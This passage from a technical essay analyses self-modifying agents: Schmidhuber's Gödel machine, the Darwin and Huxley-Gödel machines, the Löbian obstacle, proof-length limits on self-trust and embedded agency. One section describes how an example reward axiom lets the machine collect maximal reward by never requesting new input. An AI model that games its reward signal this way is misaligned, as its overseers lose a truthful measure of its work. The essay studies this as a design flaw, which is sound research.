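| Nothing useful, at either speed | 100,000 | 99,900 |

The possible gain is 179,000 and the possible loss is 100, so the change is worthwhile if the chance of the discovery is above roughly 1 in 1,800. That threshold is low, but the machine has to prove that its search meets it. In an environment where e is already the best policy, speeding up the searcher wastes 100 units. The machine needs an upper limit on the value of further search to justify deleting the searcher, and a lower limit to justify speeding it up.

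A small change to the example removes most of this problem. Suppose e and the searcher each get half of the machine's cycles. A searcher that is twice as fast can keep its old pace with a quarter of the machine's cycles, leaving three quarters for e. If e earns in proportion to its cycles, its income rises from 0.1 to 0.15, and the machine benefits even if it never finds another proof. The 1,000 cycles of installation still delay later discoveries, so the machine has to rule out an excellent discovery in the next 20,000 cycles. Giving e a larger share without a faster searcher is harder to justify, because it slows the search and the machine again needs an upper limit on the search's value.

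### Whether the first rewrite must be nearly perfect

Some critics argue from the global optimality theorem that if a rewrite has to beat every improvement the searcher would find later, the first rewrite will be almost a jump to the best possible behaviour. Such a jump is easy to find when a lever gives the maximum reward. In a more complicated world, the best strategy may be impossible to compute, or A may be too weak to prove that it is the best, and the machine may search for its whole lifetime without making a single change.

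The argument holds for rewrites that give up the search, if the searcher is good. It fails for rewrites that keep the searcher, because the later improvements are then available whether the machine rewrites now or waits. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 can therefore be better than waiting, even though it is far from the cap. The objection still applies to proof, since a machine may find a modest rewrite that is better than waiting but be unable to prove it.

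*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about a paper on self-modifying agents, considers the broader problem of how an agent with limited computing power should judge its replacements. It concludes that maximising is impossible, that accepting any option that is good enough is too weak a standard, and that Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping programs is "underspecified". The target theorem specifies what the machine has to prove, but not which axioms would let a machine with limited time prove it.

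One proposed alternative drops the comparison between rewriting now and searching further. A program O acts in the world while a separate, unchanging program M goes through all possible proofs. When M proves that another program O′ has higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with O′ and continues. It stops if it proves that the current O is the best possible. M can accept the rise from 0.1 to 0.2 immediately, because 200,000 is more than 100,000 and an even better program can replace O′ later. Keeping M fixed may do little harm in the long run. If a Gödel machine would need a century to find its first self-improvement, M could use the same century to find an O′ that can improve itself.

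Under this design, M can be greedy, accepting a small gain that prevents a larger one. Suppose O′ earns its 0.2 by selling parts of the lever, and M would have found out how to use the lever 300,000 cycles later. M accepts O′, and the machine ends up with 200,000 units when it could have had 730,000. A Gödel machine cannot make this mistake if its axioms are true, though it may fail to prove anything and earn only 100,000. M also cannot determine that further search is a waste of time unless it proves that O is optimal. The comparison leaves M out, so it does not account for the possibility that O will damage M's hardware. To account for that, M would have to predict the value of its own future search, which the design was supposed to avoid.

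### Undecidability and lack of time

Two theorems from the theory of computation raise a more general doubt. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, such as ever giving the output 1, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some computable functions have no fastest program, because for any program that computes them, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Schmidhuber accepts that such results make it possible to construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove a target theorem.

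He doesn't think this matters much, since in his view humans face the same limits. He also observes that many published theorems about machine learning are trivial by the standard of Rice's theorem, although scientists rightly don't regard them as trivial. His most convincing reply is that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

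That reply resolves the problem of undecidability for a machine with a finite life and a finite number of possible futures, provided the axioms describe the machine and its world completely. But calculating the value of each option may take longer than the machine's life. Schmidhuber acknowledges this limit too, writing that a realistic machine cannot profit from improvements that it cannot prove useful within its time and memory. How often a machine would reach this limit depends on its axioms and environment, and cannot be derived from a general theorem about undecidability.

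### Testing instead of proving

In the 1990s, before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber and his colleagues used the success-story algorithm for learners that change themselves. From time to time, the algorithm reviews a learner's changes to itself and undoes those that have not led to a lasting rise in reward per unit of time. The learner has only one life, and slow learning counts against it because the measure divides reward by elapsed time. But Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, since past success does not show that a change is the best available.

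Steunebrink was also cautious about relying on proofs alone. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he was not optimistic that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for results. He thought developers might have to spend a lot of time with their systems, testing them now and then as schools test children, and correcting them. He also distinguished between a program that changes its own running software, and may be unable to undo the changes, and one that changes a copy.

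The best-known recent system of this family, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), tests modified copies of a coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped the requirement of proof because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. The agent is ordinary Python code built around a language model that stays fixed. Even a seemingly useful change, such as adding a new testing tool, can confuse the agent in a setting the tool wasn't designed for. A better theorem prover would not be enough to solve this problem, because it would still need true axioms about how the language model reacts to the tool.

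The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It selects a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
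4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agent solved on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search. This gap is expected because the search picks the best of many noisy scores, so the result on the full benchmark is the better guide. The improvement also carried over to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

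A Gödel machine that accepts a rewrite may lose its old searcher for good. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the parent in an archive and can return to it, so it never has to show that a new agent is better than everything the parent might still produce. This helped on SWE-bench, where two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. Progress was worse when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, and also when they had the original agent write all the modifications.

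The rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents stay fixed, so in this respect the system resembles the design with O and M more than a Gödel machine. Some later systems relax this restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

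Testing also takes time. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, but an agent's score depends on how many tasks it solves, not on how long the system took to create it.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

An agent's test score measures what it can do now, but a change to the agent may also be valuable for the later changes it makes possible. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, tried to measure this longer-term value in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They borrowed the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade" for an agent and all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected performance of the agent that the system would select from that clade when the search ends.

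The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP by pooling test results. If an agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its two offspring pass 12 of 20 and 14 of 20, the estimate for the first agent is 30 out of 50, or 60%, although its own score is 40%. To choose which agent to modify, the system draws a random value for each one from a distribution centred near its estimate, then picks the agent with the highest value. The distribution is wider when there are few results, so an agent with a low estimate from a few tests can still be picked. The system decides separately which agent to test next, one task at a time, so it can avoid spending many tests on an agent that keeps failing.

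On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with the best result that an agent's descendants went on to achieve. To make the comparison fair, they left out the results most directly connected with that outcome. The correlation was 0.78, against 0.29 for the test scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine. (Both figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weights they are 0.51 and 0.41, so the advantage is less clear.)

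The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine each started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks. After 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% (34 tasks) and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% (32 tasks), a difference too small to show which method finds better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used much less computing time, 517 processor hours against 1,231. In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the share solved from 53.2% to 61.4%.

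The link to the original Gödel machine is a theorem. It says that access to a CMP oracle, a source of exact CMP values, is sufficient to implement a Gödel machine under the following assumptions:

- The objective depends only on the final agent, and there are no other rewards before the end.
- An agent's utility is its performance on test tasks, and trials are repeatable. The expected result for an agent on a task does not depend on when the test takes place or on what happened before.
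- The Gödel machine has a complete axiom system and full knowledge of the utility function.
- The computing budget is finite and known.
- Proofs use none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

The Gödel machine in the theorem has access to its current agent, one modified version of that agent and the remaining budget. It accepts or rejects the modified version, and at the end it must choose one of the last two agents. Under these rules, an agent's CMP equals the value of continuing with that agent, so the machine can keep whichever agent has the higher CMP.

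Proof time therefore does not count against the budget in this setting. A proof that takes a century uses no more of the budget than one that takes a second, and the test tasks wait in the meantime. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and contrast their setting with Schmidhuber's, where the machine has a single life and searches for proofs during time it could have used to collect reward.

The theorem also assumes an oracle that gives the exact value of waiting, which here means rejecting the modified version and trying again from the current agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has no oracle, so it estimates this value from the descendants it has already tested. The theorem does not bound the error in that estimate.

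## Whether it can trust a successor that relies on the same proofs

A rewrite that only presses a lever is easy to judge, because the new program never proves anything. But most rewrites would leave a proof searcher running, and the new version would rewrite itself again whenever it proved a target theorem. The value of such a rewrite depends on whether the new version's proofs lead to good decisions, so the machine has to prove something about proofs in its own theory, and logic limits what it can prove about them.

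Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote about this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that presents their paper, explains that proof matters for such systems because small risks of disaster add up over many self-modifications. If each modification has an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one in a hundred goes wrong is 63%. Valid proofs from true axioms carry no such risk, however many the machine relies on.

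### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

"A ⊢ φ" means that the theory A proves the statement φ. "□φ" is a sentence in A's own language that expresses the same thing, namely that some string is a proof of φ from A. For a theory A with enough arithmetic, the two theorems are:

- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if A is consistent, then A does not prove ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that A is consistent.
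- Löb's theorem: if A ⊢ (□φ → φ), then A ⊢ φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if A proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who trusts A believes this for every φ. By Löb's theorem, A can prove the formula only for statements that A proves anyway. Suppose φ is the false statement that a certain lever pays 1,000. If A could prove □φ → φ for this statement, A would also prove that the lever pays 1,000.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1. There is also a short route from Gödel's theorem to Löb's:

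1. Suppose A proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ.
2. Then A remains consistent if ¬φ is added as an axiom. Call the larger theory B.
3. B proves ¬φ, and since it also contains □φ → φ, it proves ¬□φ, which means that A does not prove φ.
4. If A does not prove φ, then B is consistent, and B can follow this reasoning. So B proves its own consistency.
5. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so A must prove φ after all.

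### A successor with the same theory

Fallenstein and Soares apply Löb's theorem to the agent described earlier, which follows a fallback policy unless its suggester supplies a valid proof that another action is at least as good. In their model, changing its own code is an action like any other. An action a may leave the agent with a new policy π′, which will respond to the next observation, o′. Leaving aside accidents that stop the agent from working as described, the expected utility of a after observation o is

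EU(o, a) = Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)),

where P′(o′) is the probability of each possible next observation and EU′ is the expected utility from then on.

Suppose the new policy has the same design as the old one, with a suggester, a fallback policy and a theory A′. The old agent can try to justify the change as follows:

1. The new fallback policy is at least as good as the old one.
2. The new agent either follows its fallback or takes an action that A′ proves to be at least as good.
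3. If A′ proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
4. The new agent therefore does at least as well as its fallback, and so at least as well as the old fallback.

A person who trusts A′ will find this argument convincing, but the old agent has to prove it in A, including step 3. If A′ is the same theory as A, step 3 is the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem restricts. A theory that proved step 3 for every action would also prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst possible policy. Without step 3, the agent can't use the argument to approve even a successor almost identical to itself.

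Fallenstein and Soares then treat a Gödel machine as an agent of this type whose fallback is to continue as the same Gödel machine. They argue that it cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory, because it cannot prove that theory consistent. It could approve successors that use weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

They also argue that the machine cannot prove a strict gain over waiting, because it cannot rule out that A is inconsistent. If A is inconsistent, the unchanged machine might happen to prove that some excellent rewrite is an improvement, and carry it out.

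This conclusion is too general. In the lever example, the bound on the value of waiting holds for anything the searcher might do later, whether or not its proofs make sense. The argument does apply when the machine needs a bound on what its own searcher will find, as in the example where a change raises the value from 0.1 to 0.2 but deletes the searcher.

An engineer who believes A's axioms can install A in a second machine without first proving in A that A is consistent, so Schmidhuber's reply that humans face the same limits does not help here.

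### The button that the agent never presses

Adding step 3 as an axiom to solve the problem makes the theory inconsistent if the axiom covers the enlarged theory, including the axiom itself. Fallenstein and Soares give an example, the procrastination paradox, in which such self-trust leads to a bad decision.

An agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything as it is, including its own code. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent sees no harm in waiting. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

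In the formal version, pressing has a utility of 1, and waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does at the next step. An agent with self-trust proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete this proof, so it takes its fallback action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The paradox did return, in almost the same form, in one proposed system that replaced proofs with probabilities.

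The paradox arises only if the agent runs forever and its utility function ignores delay. If the agent must press the button by cycle T, then at its last opportunity it cannot rely on a later step to press it, so it has to press. If later rewards count for less, pressing now is better than pressing at any later time.

### Proving the same theorems faster

Wei Dai, whose decision theory comes up again below, gave an early reply on behalf of the Gödel machine. The reason for replacing a theorem prover is to find proofs faster, not to prove new theorems. The machine therefore only has to show that the old and new provers prove the same statements:

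A ⊢ for every φ, (□_old φ ↔ □_new φ).

This is consistent with Löb's theorem, and easy to prove if the new prover uses the same axioms and rules and merely tries proofs in a better order.

But it does not show that the theorems are true, and acting on false theorems could do harm. The machine could prove a weaker result, that the new prover is an improvement if A is consistent. To act on this result, it would need a rule that lets it assume A's consistency. A machine with that rule in effect uses a stronger theory, A plus the statement that A is consistent. This stronger theory can't prove its own consistency either. The machine could then approve a copy of its old prover, but not a copy of the rule that let it approve the prover.

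Schmidhuber's target theorem partly avoids this problem because it compares two futures and does not require either to be good. An example is the faster searcher from the previous section that keeps its old pace and leaves the saved cycles to the policy e. Apart from small differences in timing, the searcher finds the same proofs at the same cycles with or without the rewrite. If one of those proofs rests on a false theorem and leads to a disaster, the disaster happens in both futures. Until then, the rewrite raises e's income from 0.1 to 0.15 per cycle, so the machine can accept the rewrite without trusting A.

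If the faster searcher instead keeps all its cycles, the machine needs some trust in the proofs, because finding them sooner is an advantage only if acting on them is good on the whole. Suppose the old searcher would find a false theorem after 400,000 cycles and carry out a rewrite that ends all income. The faster one would do so after 200,000 cycles, and the machine would lose 200,000 × 0.1 = 20,000 units.

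The comparison also means that a Gödel machine may rewrite itself as a slightly better copy but not build the same copy as a separate helper. The alternative to the rewrite is a machine that relies on the same proofs, but the alternative to the helper is no helper at all, so the machine has to establish whether the helper's decisions will be good.

### What a finite life changes

Gödel's second theorem is about proofs of any length, but a machine that stops at cycle T can write only a limited number of symbols, so a contradiction that needs more symbols than that to derive will never affect it. Let Con_A(n) be the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 from A has n symbols or fewer. If A is consistent, A proves Con_A(n) for every particular n, since a long enough calculation can check every string of up to n symbols.

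A can also prove, for any particular statement φ, that if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ is true. If such a proof exists, A proves φ, and if none exists, a calculation can show that. For a machine with a finite life, the Löbian obstacle therefore doesn't make this limited trust impossible, and the remaining question is how long these proofs are.

Proving Con_A(n) by checking every string is impractical. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews known results on shorter proofs. In 1979, Harvey Friedman showed that a proof of Con_A(n) in A needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on A. In 1986, Pudlák showed that for many theories, including the usual axioms of arithmetic and set theory, a number of symbols polynomial in n is enough. The short proofs use the fact that a proof of n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity. Although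 A cannot define truth for all its formulas, it can define truth for these and show that every line of such a proof is true.

For some theories and proof systems, Pudlák later narrowed the range to between roughly n/(log n)² and a constant times n. The difference matters a great deal to a machine that could write a million symbols of proof in the rest of its life:

| Length of the proof of Con_A(n) | Symbols for n = 1,000,000 |
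|---|---|
| √n | 1,000 |
| n/(log₂ n)² | about 2,500 |
| 10n | 10 million |
| n² | 1 trillion |
| Checking every binary string | more than 10^301,000 |

The machine would have time to write a proof of 2,500 symbols, if the searcher could find it. With a proof of 10n symbols, a machine that writes one symbol per cycle and runs for 11 million cycles would spend the first 10 million writing a proof that A is safe to use for the last million.

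*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proof that a search will fail can be longer than any proof the search covers. Suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will output D. If it finds one it outputs C, and otherwise it outputs D. In a sound theory no such proof can exist, because finding it would make the program output C. The search therefore fails and the program outputs D. Any proof of this result must be longer than k symbols, because otherwise the program would have found it.

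Duclaux and colleagues could not determine whether Con_A(n) has a proof of about n symbols in the system they use, and they know of no answer in the literature. They observe that a program with a limit on proof length has no stronger system to turn to, "only a larger budget". A Gödel machine has to take the time for that larger budget from its own lifetime.

To show that its successor's theorems are true, the machine also needs Con_A(n) for an n large enough to cover both the proof of a false theorem and the calculation that refutes it. Suppose the successor could prove a false inequality in 1,000 symbols, and the calculation that refutes it takes a billion. The resulting contradiction is about a billion symbols long, so Con_A(1,000) does not exclude it.

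### No general shortcut

The machine could avoid much of this cost if one short proof covered every length at once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows why that is dangerous. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let □_f(k) p(k) mean that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Critch's theorem is:

Suppose A proves that, for every k, p(k) holds if A has a proof of p(k) of length at most f(k). Then there is a number k̂ such that A proves that p(k) holds for every k > k̂.

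The limit f(k) has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, with an extra allowance if A needs long proofs to describe its own proofs. The square root of k would normally be enough.

Suppose p(k) means that a machine with k cycles left gains from a certain rewrite. If A proves, for every k, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most √k symbols, then A also proves that the rewrite is a gain for every sufficiently large k, even if it isn't. Because the machine's life is finite, it can prove that its proofs are trustworthy for one length at a time, but proving this for all lengths at once brings back Löb's problem.

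Critch applies the theorem to programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. The theorem is useful here because finding the proof makes its conclusion true, whereas proving that a lever pays 1,000 does not change what the lever pays.

It is unclear whether the theorem restricts a machine with a realistic lifetime, because k̂ could be larger than the number of cycles the machine will ever have. Levine lists as open problems how much longer the proof in Löb's theorem is than the proof of its premise, and how large the threshold is for a specific pair of Critch's programs.

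### Theories that trust other theories

The machine can avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem if its successor uses a different theory. In the simplest version, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, A₀ is ZFC. A₁ adds the axiom "if A₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, A₂ adds the same for A₁, and so on. An agent that starts with A₇ can approve a successor with A₆, which can approve one with A₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches A₀ and can approve no more. Logicians often show that ZFC is consistent by making an assumption about very large infinite sets, and the same assumption implies that all these theories are consistent.

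Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfying, but the limit of seven rewrites is easy to raise for a machine with a finite life. If each rewrite takes at least 100 cycles, a machine with a trillion cycles can make at most ten billion rewrites, so its designer can start it with theory number ten billion. A single rule can generate the axioms, so they need not take up much memory. Each successor can prove somewhat less than its predecessor, though the lost theorems may be irrelevant to the machine's tasks.

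The designer could use a similar sequence without assuming anything about infinite sets, by adding Con_A(N) to A as an axiom for some very large N. If A is consistent, A already proves this statement, so the axiom only saves the machine a long proof. But the axiom covers a successor that uses the old A, not one that keeps the new axiom, so the designer again needs one level for each rewrite.

These sequences do not help the machine compare rewriting with waiting, because if it waits, it keeps its present theory, the one theory whose consistency it can't easily prove.

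A sequence that counts down is no use to an agent that runs forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is sound, but these theories also prove some false statements. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a better sequence, which Fallenstein found with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. All its theories are sound, and each proves that the next is sound for statements of the form "for every number l, a certain calculation on l succeeds". One such statement is that, for every l, the agent has not destroyed the world by step l.

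When rewards are discounted and computable, "at least as good as" has this form, so the agent can keep approving successors forever. The result therefore covers the relaxed target theorem but not Schmidhuber's usual one, which uses "strictly better than" and does not have this form.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) states that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. 2-consistency rules out more kinds of false theorem than the 1-consistency described earlier. This limit does not affect a machine with a finite life, which needs only a finite part of a sequence.

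Moving to a stronger theory is harder than moving to a weaker one. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory B can prove A consistent, then A's proofs of Con_B(n) grow faster than any polynomial in n. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that, if conjectures of this kind hold, a proof in the weaker theory excludes only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. A Gödel machine that checked stronger axioms before adopting them could therefore spend most of its lifetime on the check and still rule out contradictions in very little of their use.

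### Agents that weigh probabilities

People usually accept a small risk that their reasoning is flawed. Suppose a rewrite gains 10,000 units, but there is a 0.1% chance that the successor's theory is faulty and loses 100,000. The expected loss is 100, so the rewrite is worthwhile. A Gödel machine cannot easily reason this way about A, because its expected utility averages over what the environment might do, not over whether its own mathematics is consistent.

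*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose by expected utility and do not need to prove that an action is good. It defines an agent as trusting a later version of itself if the agent does not prefer to modify that version. A property of the agent "tiles" if this trust preserves the property over time. The agents use Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have committed to before it knew which situation it would face.

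In the simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Every plan that includes self-modification has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already made all its decisions and has no later thinking to trust. They want results that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust its successor even when it can't predict what the successor will do.

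They therefore turn to an agent that chooses one response at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks it probably chose red the first time, it will choose red again and may end up with $5 when it could have had $10, so it has a reason to modify itself.

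Their main theorem excludes such cases by assumption. It shows that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, even if it knows only the rule it will use to choose later, not the choices themselves. The theorem also assumes that each modification changes the response to just one observation, and that the agent's estimate of how well it will choose is at least as high as the value of the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

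They call their results mathematical sketches and leave open how an agent with limited computing power could form such estimates. The agents in these theorems also lose no reward while they calculate.

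## Whether the machine's running time is inside its model of the world

A Gödel machine loses reward while it calculates, and its proofs can account for that loss. To that extent, its running time is part of its model of the world. But calling an agent "embedded" usually means more than this. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. That separation has several parts, and a theory can omit one of them and keep the rest.

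For the Gödel machine, the answers also depend on which part of Schmidhuber's paper one uses. His general law, s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1)), allows F to be any function of the machine's state and the environment's, but the representative machine he describes in detail is much more restricted.

| Question | General law | Representative machine |
|---|---|---|
| Does the world move on while the machine computes? | Yes, unless the designer describes a world that waits | Yes, but new input appears only on request |
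| Can the machine reason about the future steps of its own code? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the world change its code or memory? | Yes, if F allows it | Only the input x |
| Does computing affect the world other than through time and outputs? | Possibly | No |
| Can events in the world change how the hardware works? | Yes, if F allows it | No |

### A world that moves on unseen

In Schmidhuber's definition, the environment updates in every cycle, at the same time as the machine. A designer can still describe an environment that waits for the machine, such as a chess opponent who plays without a clock, with axioms under which Env stays the same until the output y changes. AIXI's turn-taking is therefore a special case. Fallenstein and Soares consider the Gödel machine somewhat more realistic than their own model, partly because it avoids the "big discrete timesteps" of that model, where the agent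 completes a whole decision in each step.

The machine does not automatically detect changes in the world, because x keeps its old value until a program requests new input. Suppose the robot with the empty fridge last requested input at 8.05, when the shop was open, and then searches for proofs until 8.35. The shop closes at 8.30, but x still shows it as open. The instruction state2theorem can add the true theorem that x contained "open" at a certain cycle around 8.35, but the time stamp records when the bits were in memory, not when the sensor produced them. To conclude that the shop has closed, the robot needs its clock and an environment axiom about opening hours.

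Schmidhuber also assumes that the delays between inputs are long enough for a program to copy each one. A program can ensure this by copying x before requesting another input, but it may then miss what happens in between. If a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and the machine needs 1 millisecond to request each one and 4 milliseconds to copy it, the machine gets 200 of them. The definition does not specify whether the environment stores the other 800. The assumption of sufficient delays therefore hides part of the disadvantage of being slow in a fast-moving world.

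The request rule also affects rewards, since these arrive as input. Schmidhuber's example of a reward axiom adds 3 to the total in every cycle in which bits 17 and 18 are both 1. Suppose these bits belong to x. Once both are 1, they stay that way if the machine never requests input again, and it collects 3 units in every remaining cycle. If 3 is also the highest possible reward per cycle, no other course of action can do better, so the machine has good reason never to request input again. The designer can prevent this by counting a reward only in the cycle after a request. The flaw comes from combining the example axiom with the request rule, and the general law requires neither.

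### Predicting its own next steps

The machine's software, including the proof searcher, is part of s, so the hardware axioms apply to it too. A proof technique can therefore derive what the searcher will do at a later cycle, within the limits on proof length and computing time described earlier. The target theorem depends on this ability because it compares two possible futures.

It also matters when a machine can examine itself. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink imagines a machine that works by day and gets access to its internal registers every night at 2.00 am. It can change anything, but it can't control when. Steunebrink calls self-reflection "an act in time", meaning it happens at a particular moment and takes time. In a Gödel machine, a proof technique can read memory whenever the schedule runs it, and a rewrite can change the schedule.

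Recent attempts to embed AIXI focus on a different kind of self-prediction, in which the agent predicts its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating them. AIXI predicts only its percepts and takes its own actions as given. They study a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts as if the same rules produced both.

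Joint AIXI can fail in a very simple world, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to an unbroken run of correct copies falls to zero as the run gets longer. For AIXI, this probability always stays above some fixed positive number. But no program can generate this sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever cause such a failure. They also show that rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

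*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with beliefs about a "universe" that includes both themselves and their surroundings. Such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma because it treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

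These agents predict their actions, but not how long they will take to compute them. Both models describe history as a sequence of actions and percepts, with no time between a percept and the next action. The agents can learn their self-models from experience, while the Gödel machine's comes from its designer. However, the Gödel machine can derive that its searcher will still be running at cycle 6,000,000, which neither model can express.

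### Orseau and Ring's two steps

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gives the strictest notion of embedding. It starts with an agent that has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per turn. Each turn, the agent chooses an action and the program it will run in the next turn. The paper then places this agent in its environment in two steps.

Space embedding moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each turn, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. This may be the proposed program, a damaged version of it, or a different one. A separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's code and returns the result instantly, so the agent's thinking takes no time.

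This step alone rules out an agent that does at least as well as every other agent in the long run in every environment. Orseau and Ring point out that an environment containing the agent's code can recognise the agent. For any given agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

Space-time embedding removes the separate device, so that the environment itself computes the agent. A time limit is no longer necessary, since the environment determines how much computing the agent can do. Let π_t be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the initial program π_1, of at most l bits, with the highest value V(π_1), where

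V(π_1:t−1) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1:t−1) · [γ_t · u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)].

- π_1:t−1 is the history of those contents from step 1 to step t − 1.
- ρ is the environment, which gives the probability of each possible next content π_t. The sum runs over all of them.
- u is the utility of the history so far, a number from 0 to 1.
- γ_t is the weight of step t. The weights add up to a finite total.

The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations. The effects of the agent and the world on each other are part of how ρ carries one step into the next. The limit l applies only to the program the designers write, and the agent may grow afterwards.

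Orseau and Ring give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The agent is a pattern of cells, and u is 1 as long as one part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose each of the next 20 steps has a weight of 1/20 and later steps have none, and a glider will hit the heart at the fifth step. Program A spends six steps calculating the glider's exact path before moving. Program B moves aside at once. A's heart survives for four steps, so A has a value of 0.2 and B has a value of 1. With space embedding alone, A would complete its calculation in a single step and survive as well.

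The formula includes running time in the model used to evaluate the agent. The agent itself need not contain ρ, u or any information about how long its computations take. Orseau and Ring write that the best agent may or may not deal with self-reference, and will do so to whatever extent is optimal for its environment. A Gödel machine, by contrast, must prove facts about its own running time before it can rewrite itself. The two theories can be combined by treating p(1) as a candidate for π_1 and asking how high its value is.

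Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau had already responded to a similar worry in 2013, in the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said that the aim was to get closer to the real world, and that any difficulty in working with the result comes from the real world itself. That is a fair defence of a definition, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which program to write. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that solving the equation would require much more insight into ρ, the universe we live in.

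### Changes to the code from outside

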